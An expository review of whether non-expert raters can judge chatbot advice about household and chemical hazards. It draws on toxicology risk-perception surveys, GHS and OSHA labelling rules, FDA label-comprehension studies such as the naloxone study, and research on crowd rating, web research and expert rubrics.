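In a British survey of more than 2,000 people, 70% agreed that everything can be toxic at a certain dose, McGill University reports. The same people might still fail the American questions, because the British question covers only half of the principle, that a harmless substance becomes harmful in a large amount. The other half is that a harmful substance can become harmless in a small amount. Someone who has heard of people dying from drinking too much water can accept the first half and still believe that any trace of a pesticide is dangerous.

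The word "exposed" could also mislead. To a toxicologist, one molecule is an exposure, but a lay person may take "exposed to a chemical" to mean that someone received a worrying amount of it. If so, the answer "will probably get cancer" is still wrong about cancer, but it doesn't prove that the lay person ignores dose. Earlier research had hinted that lay people and toxicologists meant different things by exposure, so MacGregor, Slovic and Malmfors (1999) ran a series of studies on what lay people understand by it, reported in *How Exposed Is Exposed Enough?*

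The tap-water statement avoids this problem by specifying "even a tiny amount" of a cancer-causing substance. But it is about whether respondents would drink the water, which is a choice rather than a belief about toxicology.

### How solid is the gap?

*Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001), the best-known criticism of this research, reviews the nine studies that had compared expert and lay judgements of risk. It finds little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in later ones the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic characteristics that correlate with risk judgements.

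In the Canadian survey, about 77% of the toxicologists were men, and 71% had a PhD or a medical degree. Women tend to rate risks higher than men do, both among the public and among toxicologists. A mostly male group would therefore look less worried than the public even if studying toxicology had no effect on their opinions. Only 31% of the toxicologists who received the survey returned it, so the sample may also have been unusual in other ways.

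This criticism is strongest for general ratings of worry. It less convincingly explains why 56% of the public but 9% of toxicologists thought natural chemicals less harmful. In the American survey, college-educated people answered only slightly more like toxicologists than other people did, so schooling alone probably can't account for a gap that large.

The lack of evidence on accuracy is harder to dismiss. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements of risk*, identified only one earlier study that had checked both groups' judgements against real death rates. In that study, a mixed group of 15 experts came closer to the true figures than lay people did. But the expert sample was small, and most experts do not estimate national death tolls in their work.

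The toxicology surveys don't fill this gap, because they compared the public with toxicologists and had no independent measure of the truth. The toxicologists' judgement is a reasonable reference for a basic principle such as dose, on which they nearly all agree, but not for animal tests, on which they are divided. 51% of toxicologists accept that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will do so in humans, compared with 82% of the public. Those 82% may be overconfident, but the toxicologists disagree too much among themselves for their answers to show that the public is wrong.

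### Facts and acceptable risk

People can agree about how dangerous something is but disagree about whether to accept it. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, surveyed 312 British toxicologists, and 90.7% rejected the claim that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical means probable cancer. Yet 27.5% said they would not drink tap water containing such a chemical at levels below regulatory concern. Even if the 9.3% who did not reject the claim all refused the water, at least 18% of the toxicologists rejected the claim and still would not drink it.

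The experts who refused the water may have thought that a small risk was not worth taking when other water was available. A lay person could refuse it for the same reason, so refusing does not prove ignorance. About a third of the Canadian toxicologists also said that they tried hard to avoid chemicals in daily life.

Choosing a measure of risk involves values. Bostrom points out in *Risk Perceptions* that some experts look at the worst possible outcome and others at the expected loss. Suppose one hazard kills one person every year and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people. Both kill one person a year on average, but the second has a worst case 1,000 times as bad. Someone who fears the second more has not made a factual mistake. A US National Academies guide to risk controversies describes laypeople and experts in such disputes as "solving different problems".

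Lay caution can also draw attention to something a standard assessment leaves out. Regulators often assess chemicals one at a time, but people absorb many at once. Shrader-Frechette (2024), in *Finkel, Johnson, and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes*, raises this objection to research that asks the public which risks are small enough to ignore. The British toxicologists were split on whether animal studies underestimate human risk because substances can strengthen one another's effects, with about 41% agreeing and 39% disagreeing.

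Experts have sometimes been too relaxed about small exposures. Mazur (1996), in *Why Do We Worry About Trace Poisons?*, recalls shoe shops in the 1940s where parents and sales staff looked at children's feet through an X-ray machine. Doctors then also used X-rays to shrink infected tonsils in thousands of children, a treatment that turned out decades later to cause thyroid cancer. A lay rater who objected at the time would have been right, though perhaps only because they disliked radiation.

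A rating form with only the question "Is this answer safe?" combines a question of fact with a question of value. If a lay rater flags an answer that describes a pesticide residue as harmless, the developer can't tell whether the rater thinks the stated risk is wrong or accepts the figure but finds the risk intolerable. A toxicologist can check whether the stated risk is right, but has no special authority over what risks people should have to tolerate.

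### Predictions for rating

If lay raters bring these beliefs to their work, they will probably underestimate hazards that are familiar, natural or invisible, and overestimate the danger from traces of synthetic chemicals. These invented answers illustrate such mistakes.

| Answer | Is it sound? | Predicted lay mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Apricot kernels are natural, so eat as many as you like. | No. They can release cyanide in the body. | Approves it |
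| A new house doesn't need a radon test. | No. New houses can have high levels too. | Approves it |
| A pesticide trace within the legal limit is no reason to throw an apple away. | Yes | Flags it |
| Catching a brief smell of bleach while cleaning with the window open is unlikely to cause lasting harm. | Yes | Flags it |

The prediction about synthetic traces has the best support, because the same pattern appeared in two countries and in large samples. But the data are more than 30 years old, and some of the harshness may reflect values.

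Sorting substances into safe and dangerous ones is also likely to cause the opposite mistake, in which raters miss a real danger. A rater who thinks of water as safe may see nothing wrong with giving it to a young baby. Advice to do so was one of the worst errors that Draelos and colleagues found in chatbots' answers.

Tornadoes and botulism are clear exceptions to the prediction about natural hazards, since the Oregon students greatly overestimated both. People are probably wary of dramatic natural dangers but not of a plant extract sold as a remedy.

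Invisibility is the weakest part of the prediction, because it can also increase fear, as it seems to with radiation from nuclear power. Radon, an odourless radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, shows the opposite. Bostrom reports that experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency placed indoor radon near the top of 31 environmental problems in 1987, while polls from around the same time found the public much less concerned about indoor air pollution. People may therefore overlook an unseen hazard from a cellar or a generator even if they would worry about one from a reactor.

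Leniency should be greater still when a small risk repeats. Bostrom notes that lay people add up single exposures too slowly. If a shortcut with a faulty heater has a 1 in 100 chance of starting a fire each time, then after 50 uses the chance of at least one fire is about 40%:

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

A rater who considers one use may find the advice acceptable.

Opposite biases could also cancel out in a developer's combined figures. Suppose a rater flags 40% of unsafe answers and 10% of sound ones about natural substances, but 90% of unsafe answers and 60% of sound ones about synthetic chemicals. The d′ is about 1.03 for each subject, but the rater is far stricter about synthetic chemicals. With equal numbers of answers on each subject, the combined detection rate is 65% and the false alarm rate is 35%. These rates look balanced, even though the rater misses 60% of the unsafe answers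 about natural substances. The combined d′ is only about 0.77, lower than for either subject alone.

A general instruction to flag more advice as unsafe would add to this rater's false alarms about synthetic chemicals. Separate instructions for each subject would work better, as long as the developer knew whether raters flagged too much or too little on each.

These are still predictions. The surveys asked people about hazards and general statements, which are easier to misjudge than a detailed answer that explains the dose. The experiments on AI advice by Shekar, Xu, Szymanski and their colleagues did not compare natural with synthetic hazards or large amounts with traces, so they neither support nor contradict the predictions. Most of those experiments also concerned medicine, where the public seems to understand dose best. Lay raters could therefore do worse on pesticides or cleaning products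 than the medical experiments suggest.

Researchers could test the predictions with matched answers. They could write a sound answer about a small amount of a mildly toxic food ingredient, tell half the raters that the ingredient came from a plant and the other half that it came from a factory, and see whether the second group flagged the answer more often.

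## How do regulated warnings divide the work between experts and the public?

Someone who believes that natural substances are harmless can still use a pesticide safely if the label is correct and they understand it. Safety regulation relies on this. Specialists establish the facts about a product and decide what its label must include, and for some products researchers then test whether ordinary people understand the wording. Nobody asks them whether the warning is correct, which is what a lay rater has to judge about a chatbot's hazard advice.

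### From a test result to a fixed phrase

For chemicals, the specialists follow the United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals* (GHS). Before it existed, one country could class a chemical as flammable or cancer-causing while another did not, according to the 2023 edition. Specialists in fields from toxicology to fire protection spent more than a decade agreeing on common rules. The foreword also credits their willingness to compromise, so some boundaries in the system reflect agreement as well as evidence.

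Classifying a substance that is dangerous to swallow starts with its LD50, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, measured in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The United Nations' *Health Hazards* (2009) sets numeric cut-offs for five categories of acute toxicity, and a table from the United Nations (2011) assigns fixed phrases to the categories.

| LD50 if swallowed (mg/kg) | Category | Phrase on the label |
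|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 1 | Fatal if swallowed |
| Over 5, up to 50 | 2 | Fatal if swallowed |
| Over 50, up to 300 | 3 | Toxic if swallowed |
| Over 300, up to 2,000 | 4 | Harmful if swallowed |
| Over 2,000, up to 5,000 | 5 | May be harmful if swallowed |

A substance with an LD50 of 250 gets "Toxic if swallowed", a skull and crossbones and the word "Danger". At 350 it would get "Harmful if swallowed", an exclamation mark and the word "Warning". The person who writes the label doesn't choose the adjective or the picture. Experts use their judgement earlier, when they decide which animal studies are sound and how to handle conflicting results.

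Most products are mixtures. If there is no test of the whole mixture, the classifier can estimate its LD50 from the percentage $c_i$ of each toxic ingredient:

$$\frac{100}{\text{LD50}_{\text{mixture}}} = \sum_i \frac{c_i}{\text{LD50}_i}$$

Suppose a cleaner is 10% of the substance with an LD50 of 250, and the rest is water. The estimate for the cleaner is 100 ÷ (10 ÷ 250) = 2,500, which puts it in category 5. US workplace rules leave out category 5, so under them the cleaner would need no phrase about acute poisoning by mouth, though it might need one for another hazard. The formula takes into account that harm depends on dose, a principle that lay people in the toxicology surveys often failed to apply. The GHS also applies the same criteria to natural and synthetic substances, so a writer who thinks plant extracts are gentle cannot soften the label for that reason.

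A GHS category mainly describes the harm a substance can cause, however, not how likely it is to hurt a particular person. A worker who reads "Toxic if inhaled" learns that the vapour is dangerous, but not whether one breath of it calls for an ambulance. People often ask chatbots this kind of question, and a rater could not judge the answer by comparing it with the label.

The public becomes involved after the phrases have been written. The United Nations' *Comprehensibility testing methodology* (2015), an annex to the GHS, describes how to test whether workers and consumers understand labels and safety data sheets, with particular attention to developing countries and varied literacy. The 2023 edition of the GHS simplified some of the precautionary phrases to make them easier to understand. The UN published an eleventh edition in September 2025, according to CIRS Group's *Breaking! The 11th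 Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released* (2025).

### Who does the classifying

The GHS binds nobody until a country writes it into law. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, does this through its Hazard Communication Standard. According to OSHA's *Hazard Communication Collection of Information Related Comments*, manufacturers and importers have to evaluate and classify their chemicals. They can rely on the existing literature instead of running new tests.

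The classification then determines the symbols, signal word and phrases on the label, and informs a safety data sheet with 16 standard sections. ILPI, which publishes an annotated copy of an older OSHA directive, gives this sequence. Employers use the sheets to label containers and train staff. Many household products come under other US laws, so these rules may not apply to them.

OSHA revised the standard in 2024, mainly to match the seventh edition of the GHS. The changes listed in OSHA's *Inspection Procedures for the Hazard Communication Standard (HCS 2024)* (2026) include new categories for flammable gases and aerosols, more use of non-animal tests for skin damage, and clearer rules for labelling small containers. A company that keeps an ingredient's concentration secret must now give a range from a prescribed list.

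| Who must comply | Single substances | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, importers and distributors | 19 May 2026 | 19 November 2027 |
| Employers | 20 November 2026 | 19 May 2028 |

Both deadlines for single substances have passed. OSHA moved all four dates back by four months because it had not finished its guidance in time, as it admitted in its *Hazard Communication Standard* (2026). Until the relevant date, a company may follow the 2012 version, the 2024 version or both. Two suppliers could therefore lawfully classify the same mixture differently today. A rater who used one supplier's sheet as the reference might mark down an answer that matched the other's.

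European law is more explicit about who writes the safety data sheet. The EU's main chemicals regulation, REACH, requires a "competent person" to prepare it, taking into account what its users need and already know. The supplier must make sure this person has had suitable training, including refresher courses. But REACH does not name a required degree or examination, so the supplier has a good deal of discretion over who counts as competent.

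### First aid for poisoning

US pesticide labels carry standard first-aid wording from the Environmental Protection Agency. For most products that are dangerous to swallow, the label tells people to call a poison control centre or doctor immediately, have whoever swallowed the product sip a glass of water if they can swallow, and not make them vomit unless a professional advises it. For products with a lot of petroleum solvent, the label says not to give any liquid. Someone who vomits such a solvent can draw it into the lungs, where even a small amount can cause serious damage.

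A sip of water is part of the first aid for one pesticide and a mistake for another. Someone reading the label doesn't need to know why, because specialists have already matched the wording to the product, but a lay rater checking a chatbot's answer does. A rater who remembers the usual wording from a garden spray may approve a sip of water for a child who has swallowed a solvent-based product.

The label also refers the reader to someone who can advise on the particular case. Nurses, pharmacists and physicians with training in toxicology answer the phones at US poison centres, and medical toxicologists back them up. The caller describes what happened, including the product, the amount, the time and the person's age and symptoms, and the specialist judges how serious the situation is and what to do.

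A chatbot that answers a parent's question about a swallowed product is doing the job of a poison centre specialist, because it has to apply general knowledge to one child. Its answer is therefore often better compared to a poison centre's advice than to a label, though it may look like label text. Poison centres do not rely on callers to judge whether their advice is medically correct.

### How the FDA tests whether people understand a medicine label

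Anyone can buy a nonprescription medicine without speaking to a professional, so buyers depend more on the label. US law requires wording that an ordinary person is likely to read and understand. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, sometimes requires a company to show this with a comprehension test. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends how to run one, though companies may use other methods that meet the legal requirements.

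The company first lists its communication objectives, the points that consumers have to understand, and ranks them by clinical consequence. Misunderstanding the dose could do far more harm than missing a reminder to eat healthily, so the dose would be a primary objective and the reminder a secondary one. Only primary objectives need a target, which is set before the study begins and should reflect how much a misunderstanding would matter.

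To pass, the percentage who understand must be above the target by enough to allow for chance. The FDA recommends a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for the luck of who happened to take part, and the lower end of that range has to exceed the target. For a share $p$ of $n$ people, the lower end is roughly:

$$p - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose the target for a dose instruction is 85%, and 178 of 200 people (89%) understand it. The lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 84.7%, so the label fails. If 712 of 800 people understand it, the share is still 89%, but the lower limit rises to about 86.8% and the label passes. A developer could apply the same rule to raters, which would make a rater less likely to qualify by luck after judging only 20 answers.

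The participants should include people with low literacy in proportion to their share of the population. The FDA wants literacy measured with a reading test because education level does not reliably indicate it. The agency also suggests writing labels at a fourth- or fifth-grade reading level.

Questions should make people apply the label. In one of the FDA's examples, the interviewer describes a pregnant woman who wants to take the drug and asks whether this is okay. People can guess the right answer, so the interviewer then asks an open question about why they gave it. A rating form with only "safe" and "unsafe" boxes has the same weakness, because a rater may pass a sound answer for a bad reason and the developer wouldn't know without asking.

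The guidance also warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice option, because people who do not know the answer tend to choose it as the right thing to do. This may also affect ratings of chatbot advice, since a chatbot can end almost any answer by recommending a doctor. A lay rater might give credit for that recommendation even if the person needed an ambulance or only had to rinse a child's mouth.

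### A label for naloxone

The FDA once wrote and tested a label itself, for naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses of opioids such as heroin and many strong painkillers. At the time, Americans could get naloxone only on prescription, and manufacturers had told the agency that consumer studies were a barrier to selling it over the counter. The FDA therefore designed a model label that any manufacturer could adapt, as described in the agency's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study*.

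An FDA team cut the full prescribing information down to what a bystander needs in an emergency. It asked the agency's experts and people working in addiction treatment which steps were essential. The team produced five steps with pictures: check the person, give a dose, call 911 (the US emergency number), watch and give more doses if needed, and stay until help arrives.

Contractors then planned interviews with 36 people to improve the draft and a pilot with 36 more to improve the questions, according to FDA's *CONFER OMB Approval Request Memorandum*. The main study, in 2018, had 710 participants: 430 adults who used opioids or knew someone who did, 140 teenagers and 140 other adults. A third of the participants had low literacy. The study excluded adults who had ever trained or worked as health professionals, because they might have known the answers without reading the label.

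Participants read the label at their own pace. They described aloud what they would do if they were using the product on a friend, then answered questions about other people's overdoses. The table shows the share who gave a correct or acceptable answer and the lower limit used to decide whether each item passed.

| What people had to understand | Target | All participants | Lower limit | Low literacy |
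|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for an overdose | 85% | 95.8% | 94.0% | 91.6% |
| Give the first dose | 85% | 98.2% | 96.9% | 94.9% |
| Call 911 immediately | 90% | 90.3% | 87.9% | 81.4% |
| All three of those steps | 85% | 81.1% | 78.0% | 67.5% |
| Repeat the dose every 2–3 minutes if needed | 85% | 93.8% | 91.8% | 86.9% |
| Stay until help arrives | 85% | 91.1% | 88.8% | 83.1% |
| The product treats opioid overdose | 80% | 96.5% | 94.9% | 93.2% |
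| Signs of an overdose | 80% | 94.5% | 92.6% | 87.3% |

Six of the eight items passed, as Cohen, Mahoney and colleagues (2020) also reported in *FDA Initiative for Drug Facts Label for Over-the-Counter Naloxone*. The item on calling 911 had the highest target because it mattered most. Of the 710 participants, 641 got it right, just over 90%, but the lower confidence limit was 87.9%. The item would have passed with about 655 correct answers.

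Of the 69 people who got it wrong, 44 said they would call, but only after waiting to see what happened or depending on whether the person woke up. The other 25 did not mention calling. Waiting is risky because naloxone can wear off before the opioid does, and someone who has woken up may then stop breathing again. If the person has not woken up, the cause may be something naloxone cannot treat. A lay rater who also thinks waiting is sensible could easily approve a chatbot answer that recommends it.

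Participants with normal literacy scored 94.7% on the instruction to call 911, with a lower limit of 92.3%, so it would have passed if the study had excluded people who read poorly. Paid raters presumably read well too, so an answer they find clear may still confuse many of the chatbot's users.

The results also depended on how generously the contractors marked the answers. If only strictly correct answers had counted, three of the eight items would have passed, and the share who understood what the product treats would have fallen from 96.5% to 60.1%. Deciding which imprecise answers are harmless takes knowledge of overdoses, so specialists have to set the marking rules even for a test of lay understanding.

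The FDA's reviewers judged the label adequate despite the two failures. They decided that three of the 69 wrong answers about 911 should have counted as right, which would not have been enough to pass. In another check, 22 of the 69 people who answered wrongly had mentioned 911 in later answers, though this doesn't show that they would have called immediately. The reviewers also argued that a lower limit of 88% might be acceptable for a drug that saves lives, because giving naloxone when most people call 911 is much better than not giving it.

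That is a sensible argument about public health, but accepting it meant relaxing a target that the FDA had set in advance for a label the agency wrote itself. The reviewers worked for the FDA but had not helped run the study. They did recommend that manufacturers try to improve the wording about 911.

### From understanding to action

The 2010 guidance states that comprehension data "do not predict consumer behavior". Someone may understand that they should call 911 and still hesitate because they fear the police, a possibility the FDA's reviewers raised. The participants also read the label calmly in an interview, whereas a bystander might first see it while a friend is turning blue.

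The FDA therefore uses other studies for later stages, including some that test whether people can apply a label to their own health. FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) recommends deciding beforehand which errors matter most. Suppose 1,000 people, 100 of them with diabetes, read the label of a drug that is dangerous for people with diabetes. If everyone without diabetes chooses correctly but only 40 of the people with diabetes do, 94% of the decisions are right, yet 60 of the 100 people at risk would take the drug. Reporting only a rater's overall accuracy can hide missed dangers in the same way, because most of the answers raters see are sound.

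Someone who chooses a drug correctly may still use it improperly, so companies may also have to watch people use it or simulate using it. One manufacturer's application to sell naloxone over the counter included a simulated-use study, according to FDA slides. The agency approved two naloxone nasal sprays for over-the-counter sale in 2023, according to *Early estimates of awareness and uptake of over-the-counter naloxone* (Jacobson and Powell, 2025).

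No comparable sequence exists for ratings of a chatbot's answer. A rater's approval is, at best, evidence that the answer is clear and seems right to one reader. A rating form cannot show whether a frightened parent would follow the answer's steps correctly.

### Errors by specialists

Leaving accuracy to specialists works only if they get it right, and safety data sheets have a mixed record. Kolp, Williams and Burtan (1995), in *Assessment of the accuracy of material safety data sheets*, checked 150 US sheets and found that only 11% were accurate in all four areas examined: health effects, first aid, protective equipment and exposure limits. Nicol and colleagues (2008), in *Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets*, reviewed earlier studies and also found problems with the sheets' accuracy and completeness.

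The 11% figure may overstate the problem, since one error in any of the four areas was enough to fail a sheet. It also predates the GHS, which removed much of the writer's freedom over format and wording. But fixed phrases cannot correct a wrong classification. If a company puts a category 3 substance in category 4, the label will carry the wrong standard phrase, and a comprehension test would not reveal the mistake.

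Data sheets also go out of date. Occupational Health & Safety's *HazCom 2024 Readiness* (December 2026) reported a count by SDS Manager, which sells software for managing them. Of more than 4 million current US sheets, 50.7% had not been revised since the updated rule took effect. In employers' own collections, only about one sheet in five was issued after the rule.

An unrevised sheet may still be correct. Suppliers of mixtures have until November 2027 to revise theirs, and the vendor's count measured the age of the sheets without checking their accuracy. But a developer who gave raters data sheets as the reference judgement would need a specialist to check which were current and correct.

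### A label is written once

A label differs from a chatbot mainly in that its text is fixed, so specialists can check it once and cover every copy. The 710 interviews about naloxone tested one set of instructions that manufacturers could reuse. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so an expert who approves one answer about overdoses has not approved the next.

Reviewing a sample helps less than it might seem. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous instruction in one of every 1,000 answers to a common question. The chance that an expert who reads 100 of these answers sees no dangerous one is:

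$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$$

To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 answers is dangerous, an evaluator would need to check about 3,000 answers and find no dangerous ones. That result would cover only one question and one version of the model, and the rate could change if users worded the question differently.

Small changes to tested instructions can also matter. Pink Sheet's *Green Light For First OTC Naloxone In US* reports that the maker of the first over-the-counter naloxone spray showed an FDA advisory panel a new layout that it had not tested in its human factors study, which examines how people handle the product, and that the agency was cautious about it. A chatbot can change the layout, wording and order of its instructions in every conversation, and nobody tests the new version before a user reads it.

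Fixed text also has disadvantages, because a label has to serve everyone who might buy the product and can't ask the reader anything. A chatbot could ask whether someone has called 911, explain an unfamiliar word, or leave out warnings that don't apply. These abilities are useful in an emergency if the model asks the right questions.

Developers could recover some of the benefits of a label by having specialists approve fixed passages for common emergencies and making the chatbot reproduce them exactly. Specialists would need to check each passage only once, and researchers could test it on the public, as the FDA did with naloxone. But the model would still have to choose the right passage. The usual advice to sip water, even if specialists had approved it, could be dangerous for someone who had swallowed a petroleum-based pesticide.

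## Can more raters, reference material or AI judges make up for missing expertise?

Specialists can approve a fixed passage about a swallowed pesticide, but they can't write one for every question people ask a chatbot, and paying an expert to read each new answer would be slow and expensive. Developers can spend less by pooling the judgments of several lay raters, letting raters search the web, giving them a checklist written by an expert, or having another language model do the rating.

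### Five raters instead of one

A majority vote is reliably more accurate than a single rater only if each rater is right more often than not and the raters' mistakes are independent, meaning that one rater's error doesn't make another's more likely. With five independent raters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time, but if each is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 16% of the time.

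For safety, the first condition has to hold for the bad answers in particular. The lay people in the GPT-3 experiments flagged 13% of low-accuracy answers and 5% of high-accuracy ones. If raters of hazard advice did the same, the chance that at least three of five independent raters would flag a bad answer is:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.13^{k}\,0.87^{5-k}\approx 0.018$$

So the majority catches about 2% of bad answers, far fewer than one rater alone. A developer could instead reject any answer that at least one of the five flags. This rule catches $1-0.87^5$, or about 50%, of the bad answers, but it also rejects $1-0.95^5$, or about 23%, of the good ones. The table applies each rule to 1,000 answers, of which 100 are bad.

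| Rule | Bad answers caught (of 100) | Sound answers flagged (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 13 | 45 |
| Majority of five | 2 | 1 |
| Any one of five | 50 | 204 |

The "any one flags" rule could work as a first screen. An expert who rechecked the 254 flagged answers would read about a quarter of all answers and find half of the bad ones, twice as many as in a random quarter. The other 50 bad answers would still reach users.

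The majority does so badly mainly because these raters are lenient. A developer could get better judgments from the same people by asking for a score instead of a yes or no, averaging the scores and choosing a stricter cut-off. If errors are independent, averaging $n$ raters multiplies d′ by $\sqrt{n}$. Five raters with a d′ of 0.5 would reach about 1.1. They could catch 80% of bad answers while flagging about 39% of sound ones, whereas one rater would have to flag 63% of sound answers to catch as many bad ones. On this arithmetic, 36 untrained raters would reach a very good d′ of 3.

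Shared misconceptions spoil the arithmetic. If a proportion $\rho$ of the variation in raters' errors is common to all of them, the pooled figure is:

$$d'_n = d'\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

With $\rho = 0.25$, five raters reach only about 0.8, and adding more raters cannot raise that above 1.0. The "any one flags" rule also catches fewer bad answers when raters' flags overlap. In the extreme case where all five raters flag exactly the same answers, it catches 13 bad answers instead of 50. Every rater who believes that an open door clears the fumes will pass the garage answer, so hiring more people who believe it would add cost without catching the error.

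An experiment at Google DeepMind gives some idea of how often lay raters make the same mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people from an online panel used web searches to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. If errors had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The actual majority, from about five or six ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time, so some sentences must have misled most of the people who checked them. The sentences were a general sample of Gemini's answers, and raters' errors could overlap more or less on hazard advice.

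### Crowds that matched fact-checkers

Pooling ratings has worked much better for news. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 of the articles that Facebook's algorithms had picked as candidates for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article. 1,128 Americans recruited online each read the headline and opening of 20 articles and rated their accuracy on seven scales, spending about 36 seconds per article and doing no research.

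The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. The average rating of just eight lay people, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower. Those eight could see who had published the article. Without that information it took 12 people to do about as well. With 22 people and the publisher's name, the correlation was 0.66, significantly higher than the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. (The comparison favours the crowd a little, because the average of three fact-checkers is a steadier target than any one of them.)

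A crowd of 26 who saw the publisher's name would rate a true article above an untrue one 86% of the time, equivalent to a d′ of about 1.5. Ten ratings cost roughly $0.90 per article. Individuals were much less reliable than the crowd, and Allen and colleagues warn against taking the result as evidence that individual participants could reliably spot false information.

In 2008, Snow and colleagues reported in *Cheap and Fast – But Is It Good?* that the averaged labels of about four online workers could match experts' labels on simple language tasks, such as judging the emotion in a headline. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* cites several later experiments in which fairly small groups of non-experts were about as accurate as experts at fact-checking.

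These results seriously challenge the idea that lay people cannot judge specialised claims, but they may not carry over to hazard advice. A balanced panel cancels much of the political bias because Democrats and Republicans lean in opposite directions, whereas misconceptions about hazards often lead most people to make the same mistake. In the toxicology surveys, the public was much more likely than toxicologists to think natural chemicals are less harmful, and a developer could not easily recruit an equal number of lay people with the opposite bias.

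News articles also contain more clues to their accuracy than hazard advice does. Facebook's selection favoured articles that its models had already flagged as possibly false, and many of the headlines were implausible. Allen and colleagues point out that it is easier to tell whether the earth is round or a cube than whether the Pacific's maximum depth is 34,000 or 36,000 feet. An error in the recommended distance for a generator is more like an error in the Pacific's depth, and so harder to spot.

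The crowd did best on the 102 articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed. Many household hazards have an equally clear official answer, so crowds may also do relatively well on those. Even on these articles, though, a crowd of 26 correctly judged whether an article was true only 83% of the time. That might be good enough for deciding how prominently to show an article in a news feed, as Allen and colleagues propose, but it is much less reassuring for advice that could kill someone.

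### Letting raters look things up

A rater who doesn't know whether it's safe to run a generator in an open garage can easily find the official rule by searching. Searching helps less when no page answers the question directly or when the rater doesn't know what to look for.

The most discouraging result comes from GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the human scores. Skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, after spending an average of more than 30 minutes on each question with full access to the web. Random guessing would have given 25%. Experts who had a PhD in the field or were working towards one got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised later. If people guessed at random when they didn't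 know an answer, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%.

GPQA is now mostly of historical interest as a test of AI, because later models have done far better than the 39% GPT-4 scored when the questions came out. The human scores are still a useful warning, but they exaggerate the problem for household hazards, because GPQA's questions, unlike the one about the generator, were designed to be hard to answer with a search engine. A household question closer to GPQA's would be one about several cleaning products in one drain, where a rater might find a page on each product but nothing on the combination.

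Judging a finished answer is also different from answering a question, because the rater starts with a suggestion. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this with 106 UK-based freelancers. Each answered 48 two-option questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. They first saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and knew that the model was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online without using other AI systems. The pay was good, at $17.50 a question, and on nearly all questions the last 39 participants also earned a $15 bonus if they answered correctly.

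GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. After doing research, participants judged those answers correctly 74% of the time, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought each list had at least one point that would steer a non-expert towards the truth. The group with the lists was right 73% of the time, no better than the others. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

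Participants with these scores could still have caught some errors. For example, if they rejected 10% of the right answers, they must have rejected about 26% of the wrong ones to be right 74% of the time overall. That would be a d′ of about 0.6, which is hardly better than the GPT-3 participants managed without any research, though these questions were probably harder.

Choosing sources takes expertise too. *SuperGPQA* (2025), a much broader set of graduate-level questions, initially used crowd workers to look for material. Experts always judged the resulting questions too easy or unreliable, so only experts did the job after that. Some of them still trusted exercise websites whose answers were wrong.

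Lay people do better when someone else has picked the source and they only have to compare the answer with it. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), coders with no clinical expertise compared Google's AI Overviews with the pages they cited. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview said to keep the child awake, and the coders could see that none of the cited pages said so. An automated checker agreed with the coders on 81% of a sample of 100 statements from the overviews.

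A check like this only shows whether a source supports the advice. The advice may be correct even if the source doesn't support it, and the source itself may be wrong. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an overview and how accurate it was by physicians' standards.

### Checklists written by experts

An expert can write one rubric per question instead of judging every answer. Other people, or a model, can then check any number of answers against it. This invented rubric for the generator question is an example.

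| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says to run the generator outdoors only | +10 |
| Gives a distance of at least 20 feet from the building | +7 |
| Recommends a working carbon monoxide alarm | +5 |
| Says a garage is safe with the door open | −10 |

The outdoor answer earns all 22 points. The garage answer earns 5 for the alarm and loses 10 for the garage, so it scores −5. A rater who had never heard of carbon monoxide could work out both scores correctly.

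The best-known rubrics of this kind are in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese counterpart, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. For example, an answer gains 7 points for explaining that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the answer's total points divided by the maximum possible.

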